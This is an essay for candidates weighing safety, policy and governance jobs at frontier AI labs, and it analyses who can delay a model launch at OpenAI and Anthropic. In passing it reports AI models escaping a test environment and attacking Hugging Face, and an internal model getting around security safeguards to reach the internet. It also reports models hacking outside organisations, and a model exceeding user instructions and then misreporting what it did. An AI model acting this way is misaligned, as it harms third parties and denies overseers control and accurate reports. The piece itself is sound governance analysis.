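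There is little public evidence. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking abilities, so the new structure did not prevent every delay. But OpenAI hasn't said who made that decision, and it came only weeks after its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Almost any structure might have led to a delay then. A delay that nobody outside the company had demanded would be much better evidence for Chen.

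### What happened when Preparedness changed hands

OpenAI's Preparedness team had three heads in under three years, with a gap of about ten months when nobody publicly held the title.

| Period | Head of Preparedness | Next job at OpenAI | Who took over the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | AI reasoning | Candela, with Tejal Patwardhan running it day to day |
| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Healthcare applications | Several teams, with governance under Sandhini Agarwal's committee |
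| About March 2025 to February 2026 | Nobody named | – | The same teams and committee |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Self-improving AI | Separate leads for each risk, under Saachi Jain |

Mądry's move is the best example of influence that depended on one manager. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". If this one anonymous opinion is right, the people under Mądry had influence mainly because he did, and they lost much of it when OpenAI reassigned him. Staff departures were also weakening safety work at the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 staff working on AGI safety remained by August.

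When Candela left the team, influence seems to have moved elsewhere in the company. OpenAI put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that Agarwal chaired, and a spokesperson said she was deciding which protections a model needed. Someone who had joined Preparedness to help make those decisions would now have needed to work for Agarwal. That would not have lasted either, because OpenAI had designed the group's leadership to rotate every year. Agarwal left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

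Scandinaro started with strong public support. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reports that when Sam Altman announced the appointment in February 2026, he wrote that he looked forward to working with him "very closely" on changes across the entire company. About five months later, Scandinaro moved to a narrower job on the implications of AI that improves itself. He may have wanted the move, and OpenAI denies that it disbanded his team. Still, someone who joined his team in March because of Altman's promise would have had a different boss by August.

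A candidate can ask how many managers the job has had in the past two years and which of its powers are in writing. A written rule that the person in this job must review every launch may outlast a change of boss, but an invitation to the boss's weekly meeting with the chief executive probably won't.

### Evidence from bank risk officers

Banks offer better data than AI companies, because many have employed risk officers for decades and their losses are public. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From company filings for 1994 to 2009, they recorded six things about each bank in each year:

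- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer ranked as an executive
- whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined these into one index using principal component analysis, which weights the items so that a single score captures as much of the variation between banks as possible. They measured danger mainly by tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which had a mean of 4.7%.

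Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk the next, even after Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for lasting differences between banks.

The job title alone was a poor guide. Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all had one by 2008, including those that did badly in the crisis. Rank and pay varied much more. Across all banks and years, the risk officer was an executive in 40% of cases and among the five best-paid in 21%.

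It is less clear that strong risk officers caused the lower risk. Before adjusting for size and other differences, banks with an above-median index had significantly lower tail risk on average, but the correlation between the index and tail risk was not statistically significant. A bank's caution might also lead it both to take fewer risks and to give its risk officer a higher rank. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks with high tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following years, and they didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but they believe both explanations are partly true.

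A senior, well-paid head of safety is a good sign about a company under either explanation. But if the company gave her that rank because it was already cautious, it would probably make similar decisions without her, so she would have little influence.

The study can't settle the argument about OpenAI's reorganisation, because its index does not record whom the risk officer reports to. It does support looking at rank, pay and whether a board committee is active, though these findings apply imperfectly to AI companies. The study covered 72 banks, and there are only a few frontier AI companies to compare. A bank's shareholders lose money when its risks go wrong, but much of the harm from an AI model may fall on outsiders and barely affect the share price. The index also describes the most senior risk officer, so it offers little evidence about a policy manager four levels down.

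### Compliance and privacy staff

American prosecutors sometimes have to judge whether a company's compliance staff, who check that it obeys the law, have any real power. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists three "fundamental questions" for them, including whether the company applies its programme in good faith, or in other words, whether the programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively". Prosecutors judge each company individually, considering its size, industry and regulation.

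Under the September 2024 update, prosecutors also look at whether compliance staff can get data in time to test the company's controls, and how their resources and technology compare with those elsewhere in the company, according to KPMG's *Corporate Compliance* (2024). A candidate can apply both tests to a safety job. A launch reviewer who can open the raw test results is in a stronger position than one who has to wait for the research team's summary, wherever they sit on the organisation chart.

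This guidance is written for prosecutors and has no figures on whether companies that meet the criteria break fewer laws. It also concerns legal duties, which a prosecutor can enforce. Many disagreements about an AI launch are between legal options, so an AI company has less reason to fear an outsider's judgment of how much power its safety staff have.

Research on corporate privacy staff suggests that a company can have both integration and independence. Rakova and colleagues cite work by Bamberger and Mulligan, who recommend putting privacy on the board's agenda, appointing a specialist to work across departments, and building expertise inside the business units. An AI company could similarly place safety staff in its research teams and have their head report to a board committee. For candidates, integration itself is therefore less of a concern than integration without a route to the board.

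### Two sketched chains

The two chains below are invented, though the launch reviewer's follows OpenAI's structure after July 2026. The first is for a policy job under government affairs:

Policy manager → head of public policy → head of government affairs → chief executive

Although only two managers separate this job from the chief executive, neither has authority over launches, and both probably earn their promotions through good relations with governments. No one below the chief executive oversees both government affairs and product, and the chief executive won't step into many disputes on a policy manager's behalf. The policy manager can expect some influence over what the company tells regulators and which laws it supports, but very little over whether it releases a model.

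She has more influence if a government has a say before release. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* says that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 after the US government had approved it. Someone who handles such approvals has to learn about a launch early and can warn colleagues what officials won't accept. She would also have more influence if the job came with authority over product rules, as Anthropic's cyber policy role does.

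The second chain is for a launch reviewer:

Launch reviewer → head of safety → vice-president of research and safety → chief research officer → chief executive

This chain has three managers in the middle, but all of them deal with the models themselves. The reviewer has a good chance of hearing about problems early and winning small changes, such as an extra test. She will find it harder to win an objection that would delay a launch, because the vice-president answers for research progress as well as safety and may settle the matter alone. She also depends heavily on the head of safety, who at OpenAI was an interim appointment in July 2026. If the reviewer has a written right to take an objection to a board committee, this is clearly the better job for influencing launches. Without that right, one change of manager could leave her with little more say over launches than the policy manager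 has.

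## Finding out who may delay a launch

A candidate can work out much of a job's formal power before the first interview, because frontier AI companies publish many of the rules that define it. For example, whether a launch reviewer can take an objection to the board may depend on a single sentence in a company document. Most of these rules are in the company's safety framework, which describes its launch gates (the reviews a model must pass before the company trains it further, uses it internally or releases it).

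### Five levels of authority

A person's formal power over a launch is at one of five levels:

- She is informed. Someone tells her about the launch, but nobody has to wait for her reply.
- She advises. She can give her view beforehand, but the company may decide without asking for it.
- She must be consulted. Nobody may decide until she has given her view, though they can then reject it.
- She must sign off but can be overridden. The launch needs her written approval, unless someone more senior decides to go ahead without it.
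- She can veto. If she refuses, the launch stops, and nobody can reverse her decision.

A candidate can tell the levels apart by asking what happens if the person in the job says nothing, and what happens if she says no. If she only advises, the launch goes ahead without her answer. If the company must consult her, the launch has to wait for her answer, but her vice-president can disagree with her objection and go ahead. If the launch needs her sign-off and she refuses, he has to find someone with the authority to override her, and that person has to take responsibility for the launch.

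Requiring a reviewer's sign-off can give her influence even if the senior person who can override her never takes her side. Suppose a launch reviewer raises ten objections a year and her vice-president rejects seven. If he only has to consult her, she wins three. If he needs her sign-off and only the chief executive can override her, he has to take each of the seven to the chief executive. The vice-president may decide that three aren't worth escalating and give way, so she wins six, even though the chief executive would have overridden her every time.

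The same person can have different levels of authority over different decisions. Anthropic's cyber policy lead is responsible for the rules on who gets sensitive capabilities, which may amount to a sign-off on access, but might only advise on whether to release the model.

### Reading OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It defines a High level of capability and a more dangerous Critical level for each area. Before a release, staff test the model and send a report to the internal Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has reached either level. If it has, staff write a second report describing the safeguards, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone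 he designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

By the definitions above, the group only advises, although this looks like a duty to consult it. OpenAI adds that its leaders can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The leaders also appoint the group's chair and members for one-year terms, so they can decline to reappoint someone who objects too often.

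When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision. A model outside the framework doesn't need either report, so this decision can matter more than any later recommendation.

OpenAI's board can reverse a launch decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from the company's leaders and halt a release, and this power to halt is the closest thing OpenAI has to a safety veto. However, the committee may not know when to use that power. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, but the framework doesn't explicitly require anyone to tell the board when the chief executive rejects a recommendation. A candidate for a governance job could ask who prepares the committee's papers and whether they include rejected advice.

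OpenAI doesn't name product policy managers or enforcement analysts in this process, but both supply evidence for it. OpenAI can show that a model is safe enough to release by showing that only trustworthy customers will get its dangerous capabilities, and policy managers write the rules for that. It can also show that monitoring will catch misuse before it does much harm, and for this it suggests looking at the monitoring teams' response times and past performance. If a team promises to review suspicious accounts within a day but takes three, the advisory group has a reason to find the safeguards inadequate. That could delay the launch, even though the team's analysts have no say over it.

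A governance employee who compiles the reports is closer to the decision. Her work is a required step if the launch has to wait for a missing report; otherwise she is only keeping records.

The framework lets any employee, even one with no role in a launch, request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. A candidate can ask current staff whether they have ever requested one and how long it took.

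### What the gate covers

A gate that applies only to public release comes after the company has trained the model, when staff may already depend on it. OpenAI's 2025 framework mostly concerns release but also covers powerful agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI uses only internally. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

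OpenAI has since added earlier checks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that it should not continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, without structured safety documentation. It was still working on a framework for this. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The same post says that staff "may" review their conclusions with the advisory group. A safety employee now has more occasions to object, but the word "may" doesn't guarantee that the group will hear her.

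OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This document refers readers to the older framework for details of who decides, but adds a duty to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail.

The table compares OpenAI's two frameworks with what Anthropic's prospectus and job adverts indicate about its own process.

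| Source of the rules | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Record of decisions and overrides | What the gate covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, with the November 2026 changes | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his designee | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | OpenAI documents the group's reasoning; no explicit duty to report an override to the board | Internal use and release; also development at the Critical level |
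| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts | As above | As above; the Irish subsidiary's board oversees risk for EU purposes | A written justification for accepting the risk | Released models and some internal use |
| Anthropic: prospectus and job adverts | Reviewers, whose reviews a programme manager collects | Unclear from the prospectus | The board, most of which an independent trust can replace | The programme manager records each model's obligations; a candidate should ask about overrides | Training and release, judging by the programme manager's duties |

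A candidate with an offer from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI can fill in the same columns. California's act requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, so a current one should be available. The most useful sentences are usually those on how the company handles disagreements and urgent cases, because one line there may let leaders skip a review that the framework describes over several pages.

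### Rules that the company can rewrite

A company that can rewrite its framework can also remove the power the framework gives to a job. OpenAI once said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". It loosened this commitment in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts were split over the update, though several praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

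To lower its own requirements under the new rule, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's model exists and lacks comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Safety staff can check these conditions, but a reviewer who could once point to a fixed limit may now have to argue about another company's model.

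Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers could overtake it and the world might be no safer. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has since made a related argument that common standards would let companies take more precautions without falling behind competitors.

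The main objection is that Anthropic no longer promises to stop when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safeguards. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

The change makes it harder for a safety employee to get a pause. Under the old policy, she needed to persuade executives that the safeguards were inadequate, and could then hold them to the pledge. Now she also has to persuade them that Anthropic is far enough ahead, and she is unlikely to be the company's expert on that. Suppose she has a 40% chance of winning the argument about safeguards and, if she does, a 25% chance of winning the one about the lead. If Anthropic would have kept its pledge, her chance of getting a pause falls from 40% to 10%.

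A company can pause without having promised to. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. But a delay that executives choose doesn't give an employee a rule to cite the next time.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the framework again. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the text before any model became that capable, though the timing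 still looks bad. Candidates should ask which version applies now and whether the job they are considering appears in it.

They should also ask who may change it. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, those who can propose changes are the Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and five named officers:

- the head of safety systems
- the head of preparedness
- the chief information security officer
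- the chief compliance officer
- the general counsel

OpenAI's legal department oversees the process and determines which updates the framework needs, so a governance employee there may have more influence over the text than a product policy manager who knows the models better. A right that belongs to a title also can't be used while the post is vacant. The head of preparedness may propose changes, but OpenAI seems to have had nobody in that post since Dylan Scandinaro moved to another job in July 2026.

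OpenAI must present any material change in its rules to the board's safety committee, and publish the change with its reasons within 30 days. The company can still weaken a rule, but it would be hard to do so quietly.

### Who stands above the framework

The chief executive answers to the directors, who answer to whoever can remove them. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its prospectus describes an unusual arrangement based on two special shares.

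Founder LLC, a company whose members are Anthropic's seven founders, holds one share that gives it a majority of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the amended prospectus, reports that the share carries 50.1% of those votes and that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. Four founders who agree can therefore direct a majority. Each founder also reportedly has about 1.6% through ordinary shares, which would bring their combined total to about 61%.

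The other share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees. Anthropic says it designed the trust to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders' votes control who fills the other three seats.

Wise (2026) wrote in *Anthropic IPO Live* that no one would be able to outvote the founders. That is true of general shareholder matters, but the founders can't use their 50.1% to choose most of the board.

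Neither the shareholders nor the trust could help a safety employee much in the week before a launch. Shareholders don't vote on individual models, and the trust doesn't manage daily operations. If Dario Amodei, the chief executive, rejected her objection, the trustees would have to hear about it before they could replace directors. A new board majority could then instruct or replace him, but the model would probably be on sale by that time.

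Stokel-Walker found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A candidate should check the current Responsible Scaling Policy for who approves a release, then ask whether this committee can stop one and whether staff can approach it directly.

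The trust's independence is also open to question. Anthropic's founders helped to select the first trustees, and Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In June, before the listing, Fortune (2026) described a paper that identified a possible "kill switch" for a supermajority of investors. By November, Stokel-Walker was saying that any change to the structure would be very difficult because several parties would have to agree.

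OpenAI's history is a reason to be cautious about such powers. In November 2023 its board fired Sam Altman. He returned as chief executive four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so this wasn't a failed safety veto. Still, the directors lost a dispute with the chief executive that they had the formal power to win.

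### Duties from outside the company

A power is more secure if the company needs someone else's agreement to remove it. Stokel-Walker reports that the authority of OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release comes from a memorandum the company signed with California's attorney general in October 2025. The committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation but not on the board of the commercial company the foundation controls. Many of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards, and Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, worries that the prospect of profits may sway them.

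Even this agreement might change. One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock-market listing, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask for amendments.

Legal action can affect a safety job too. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Executives facing such a case may hesitate to dismiss a written objection because a court could later read it, but they may also prefer that nobody put objections in writing for the same reason.

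Audits could similarly strengthen a required step. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If the auditors check whether a company followed its own framework, they should notice a launch that skipped a review, and managers will have more reason to wait for the review. Someone who starts a job in January 2027 won't have this help for at least a year.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is weaker because it is voluntary, and a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty, but an employee can still quote her employer's promise in a meeting. By the start of December, OpenAI had also proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom notes that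 the proposal left open how to enforce this.

OpenAI has cited the accord as one reason for admitting embedded evaluators from outside the company. But Altman had promised this on 12 September, before the accord, when he matched Anthropic's pledge to give such evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November give evaluators much less access. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the four pilots are short and narrow, and that the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees at all, according to a safety researcher quoted by NPR, the American public broadcaster.

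The four groups have different tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

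According to thezvi, none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce may come closest, since a second stage planned for early 2027 would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

Outside evaluators help an employee most when they study the same problem she does. A manager who dismisses a warning about weak monitoring during training risks reading the same warning later in Apollo's published report. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. A product policy manager who thinks the company is giving too many customers access to a hacking tool gets little support from Apollo's assessments, because the first ones concentrate on training and internal use. She still has to rely on whatever sign-off authority her own job gives her.

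## Checking what happened when safety objections met launch dates

A reviewer may have a written right to sign off on launches, but you can tell whether executives respect it only when it conflicts with something they want, such as a launch date. Similarly, a restaurant owner will readily follow a rule to close the kitchen if the main fridge fails on a quiet Monday. A new chef learns more by asking what happened when the fridge failed on a fully booked Saturday.

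A candidate can learn little about a safety reviewer's influence from most AI launches, because when nobody has a serious objection, powerful and powerless reviewers both approve. A contested launch is much more useful, especially where the written rules permit either result. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the chief executive decide without waiting for the internal advisory group, so a candidate can't predict from the text what he will do when the group objects.

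### Five questions for each case

A candidate can put the same questions to any launch that caused an argument:

- **Who objected, and when?** An objection is better evidence of influence if someone made it before the decision, to a person who could act on it.
- **Who decided?** If the chief executive decided alone, the case is mostly evidence about him, and it may be out of date once he leaves.
- **What did the delay cost, or what would it have cost?** Executives can grant a week on a minor feature without taking safety very seriously.
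- **Did an outside event force the decision?** An attack, a lawsuit or a demand from a regulator can stop a launch even if the safety staff stay silent.
- **Did someone in a non-research job play a part?** Press reports usually mention "researchers" or "safety staff", which is little help to someone with an offer in product policy.

Public accounts rarely answer all five. A missing answer is a reason to leave the estimate alone, not to assume the worst.

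### Two early launches that went ahead

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint board to review new models before release. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed this, then confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

Nobody needed to overrule an objection in this case. If the board's members hadn't heard about the test, they had no chance to object, whatever their formal powers. A launch reviewer at a company that supplies models to partners should find out whether the partners' releases go through the same review.

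The dispute over GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was about how long staff had to test the model's safety. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports from unnamed sources that they had only nine days. One employee told the Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI told the newspaper that it hadn't cut corners, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

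The remark suggests that senior people didn't expect the tests to change the launch date. The party itself proves little, because a company has to book a venue in advance and can always cancel. The testers may also have improved the launch without delaying it. If they found a problem on the fourth day, engineers could still have added a safeguard by the ninth.

These accounts don't name the person who set the date or anyone who asked for a delay and was refused. According to Meyer, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team, so she may have settled this one. She left later that year.

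Both cases predate OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation and the safety reviews it has since added before internal use and release. They show that a safety review could be missed or rushed at that time, but they should only slightly change an estimate of how much influence a job starting in 2027 would have.

### The policy executive who opposed "adult mode"

The best-documented dispute involving a non-research job was over ChatGPT's "adult mode", a feature Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that would let the chatbot write erotica for verified adults. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president of product policy, told colleagues that she opposed the plan. Her team wrote the rules and safeguards for how people may use the company's products. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of absence.

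The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, and Futurism relays both sides. OpenAI says that it dismissed Beiermeister because she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised at work. Beiermeister calls the allegation "absolutely false".

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The order of events fits retaliation, but it also fits a misconduct case unrelated to her objection. It would help to know whether the complaint against her came before or after she spoke up, and whether equally senior people who objected as openly kept their jobs.

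OpenAI delayed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). On 6 September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it still had no launch date.

Beiermeister got the outcome she had argued for about two months after she lost her job. It is hard to know how much she contributed, because there were many other reasons to drop the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* lists several. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the feature, and employees and investors were worried too. The company's age-checking system wrongly classified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so the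 system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults.

OpenAI gave a commercial reason. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that the company said it was refocusing on other products, as it had when it closed its video app, Sora, less than a week earlier. OpenAI also faced outside pressure. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had created images that undressed real people, including minors, and several regions had banned it. OpenAI was also facing lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in users' suicides.

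Beiermeister may have convinced some of the employees who later raised concerns, and so had influence even after she left. Or the company might have dropped the project over the age-checking figures without her. The case doesn't show that product policy staff can stop a feature at OpenAI, but a vice-president did openly oppose one and was gone before the company dropped it. A candidate should weigh that risk even if her opposition didn't cause her departure.

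### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's Astra models provide two more recent cases. In August 2026 the company isolated some of its testing of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, Tom's Guide reported. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations before making it more widely available. OpenAI says the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

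The eventual restriction matters more to a policy candidate than the wait. Someone had to decide which customers could use the hacking capabilities and which requests the public version should refuse. OpenAI has advertised for policy managers to do this kind of work, so a non-research employee may well have shaped the result. But the company hasn't said who made those decisions or who, if anyone, objected to a wider release.

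The attack on Hugging Face had also happened only weeks earlier, so executives in August had little need for a memo to know that a model skilled at hacking was dangerous.

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). These findings concern the work of Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capabilities against its unauthorised behaviour.

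KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* is better evidence that staff influenced a launch. It reports that OpenAI's researchers voiced the concerns that halted the model. Halting it was also a considerable sacrifice, since a company that cancels its next flagship gives rivals time to catch up.

But that same month, an internal OpenAI model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Business Standard reports that OpenAI responded by pausing training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and said the pause hurt its competitive position. So when researchers warned that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions, executives had just seen another model do something similar. The warning might have failed without that earlier incident. The reports also credit researchers, and don't mention anyone from policy, governance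 or launch review.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pre-training is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic says its own delay did not follow an incident. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it had at the time, mainly better protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and better alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

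Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. It had already postponed some launches because its safeguards weren't strong enough to prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. These launches are more relevant to a candidate for a safeguards job than the training delay, because enforcement analysts and policy staff know a lot about how customers misuse a model and may have supplied some of the evidence that the protections were too weak.

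#### What six weeks cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. Each week of delay may also matter more than it did a year ago. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

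Anthropic's share price gave no sign that shareholders punished Amodei for the delay. The shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* points out that they were also recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise isn't a good measure of what investors thought of the delay.

Anthropic could also expect some benefits. Amodei was asking Congress for a law that would slow the whole industry, which is easier to ask for after slowing down yourself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Amodei explains in the essay that many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Someone weighing an offer from Anthropic is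 therefore part of the audience for an announcement like this. These benefits don't make the announcement insincere, but they do mean that Anthropic gave up less on balance.

#### Whether it was a real delay

Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the announcement was safety-washing. Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage of work on them, in which case a gap before the next pre-training run would have been normal. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a false claim this public. A third, RogerDearnaley, pointed to other sacrifices, such as moving researchers onto safety work.

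The replies make an outright sham less likely, but they don't show how long the gap would have been otherwise. An internal training schedule from October would help a great deal. If the schedule had the run starting in November on reserved computers, Anthropic gave up six weeks, but if the computers were going to be busy until January anyway, it gave up much less.

#### Whether staff caused it

Six days before the essay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

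An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills about the delay for the same article that reported the alarm, so the decision came before the story, and public embarrassment over the story can't have caused it. Employees may still have pressed for a delay in private for months. Or Amodei may not have needed persuading, since he had publicly called for a slower pace in September.

His own caution is a good sign about the company but, as with the bank risk officers, weak evidence of how much influence a job there carries. Such decisions also may not be entirely voluntary. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced by circumstances in ways that are not obvious.

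### Why a delay alone doesn't show who caused it

Several of the 2026 delays came soon after a serious incident, so it is hard to tell whether the incident, the staff's objections or both led to the decision.

Suppose a candidate thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's executives listen to safety staff when it is expensive. After a serious incident, executives who listen might delay the next model 90% of the time. Executives who don't listen might still delay it 70% of the time, because customers, courts and officials are watching. Seeing a delay after an incident would therefore raise the candidate's estimate only from 30% to about 36%.

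In a quiet period, both kinds of company would delay less often, perhaps 20% of the time if executives listen and 4% if they don't. A delay then raises her estimate from 30% to about 68%. All these figures are invented, but an expected delay would still be weak evidence, much weaker than a surprising one, if the numbers were somewhat different.

By this reasoning, Anthropic's delay should count for more than the restrictions on Astra, if the company's account is accurate. But Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had hacked three organisations, and OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by their models between July and September. An executive can have all these incidents in mind and still truthfully say that no particular one prompted a decision.

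Staff may still have influenced a safety change that followed an incident. Suppose a governance manager writes a plan in May for testing dangerous models in isolation, and nobody reads it. In July a model attacks another company. Executives want to do something by Friday, and they adopt her plan because it is the only one available. If the runner-up for her job would not have written the plan, she had real influence over the company's response, even though a newspaper would reasonably report that the company had responded to the attack.

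### Evidence that staff changed a decision

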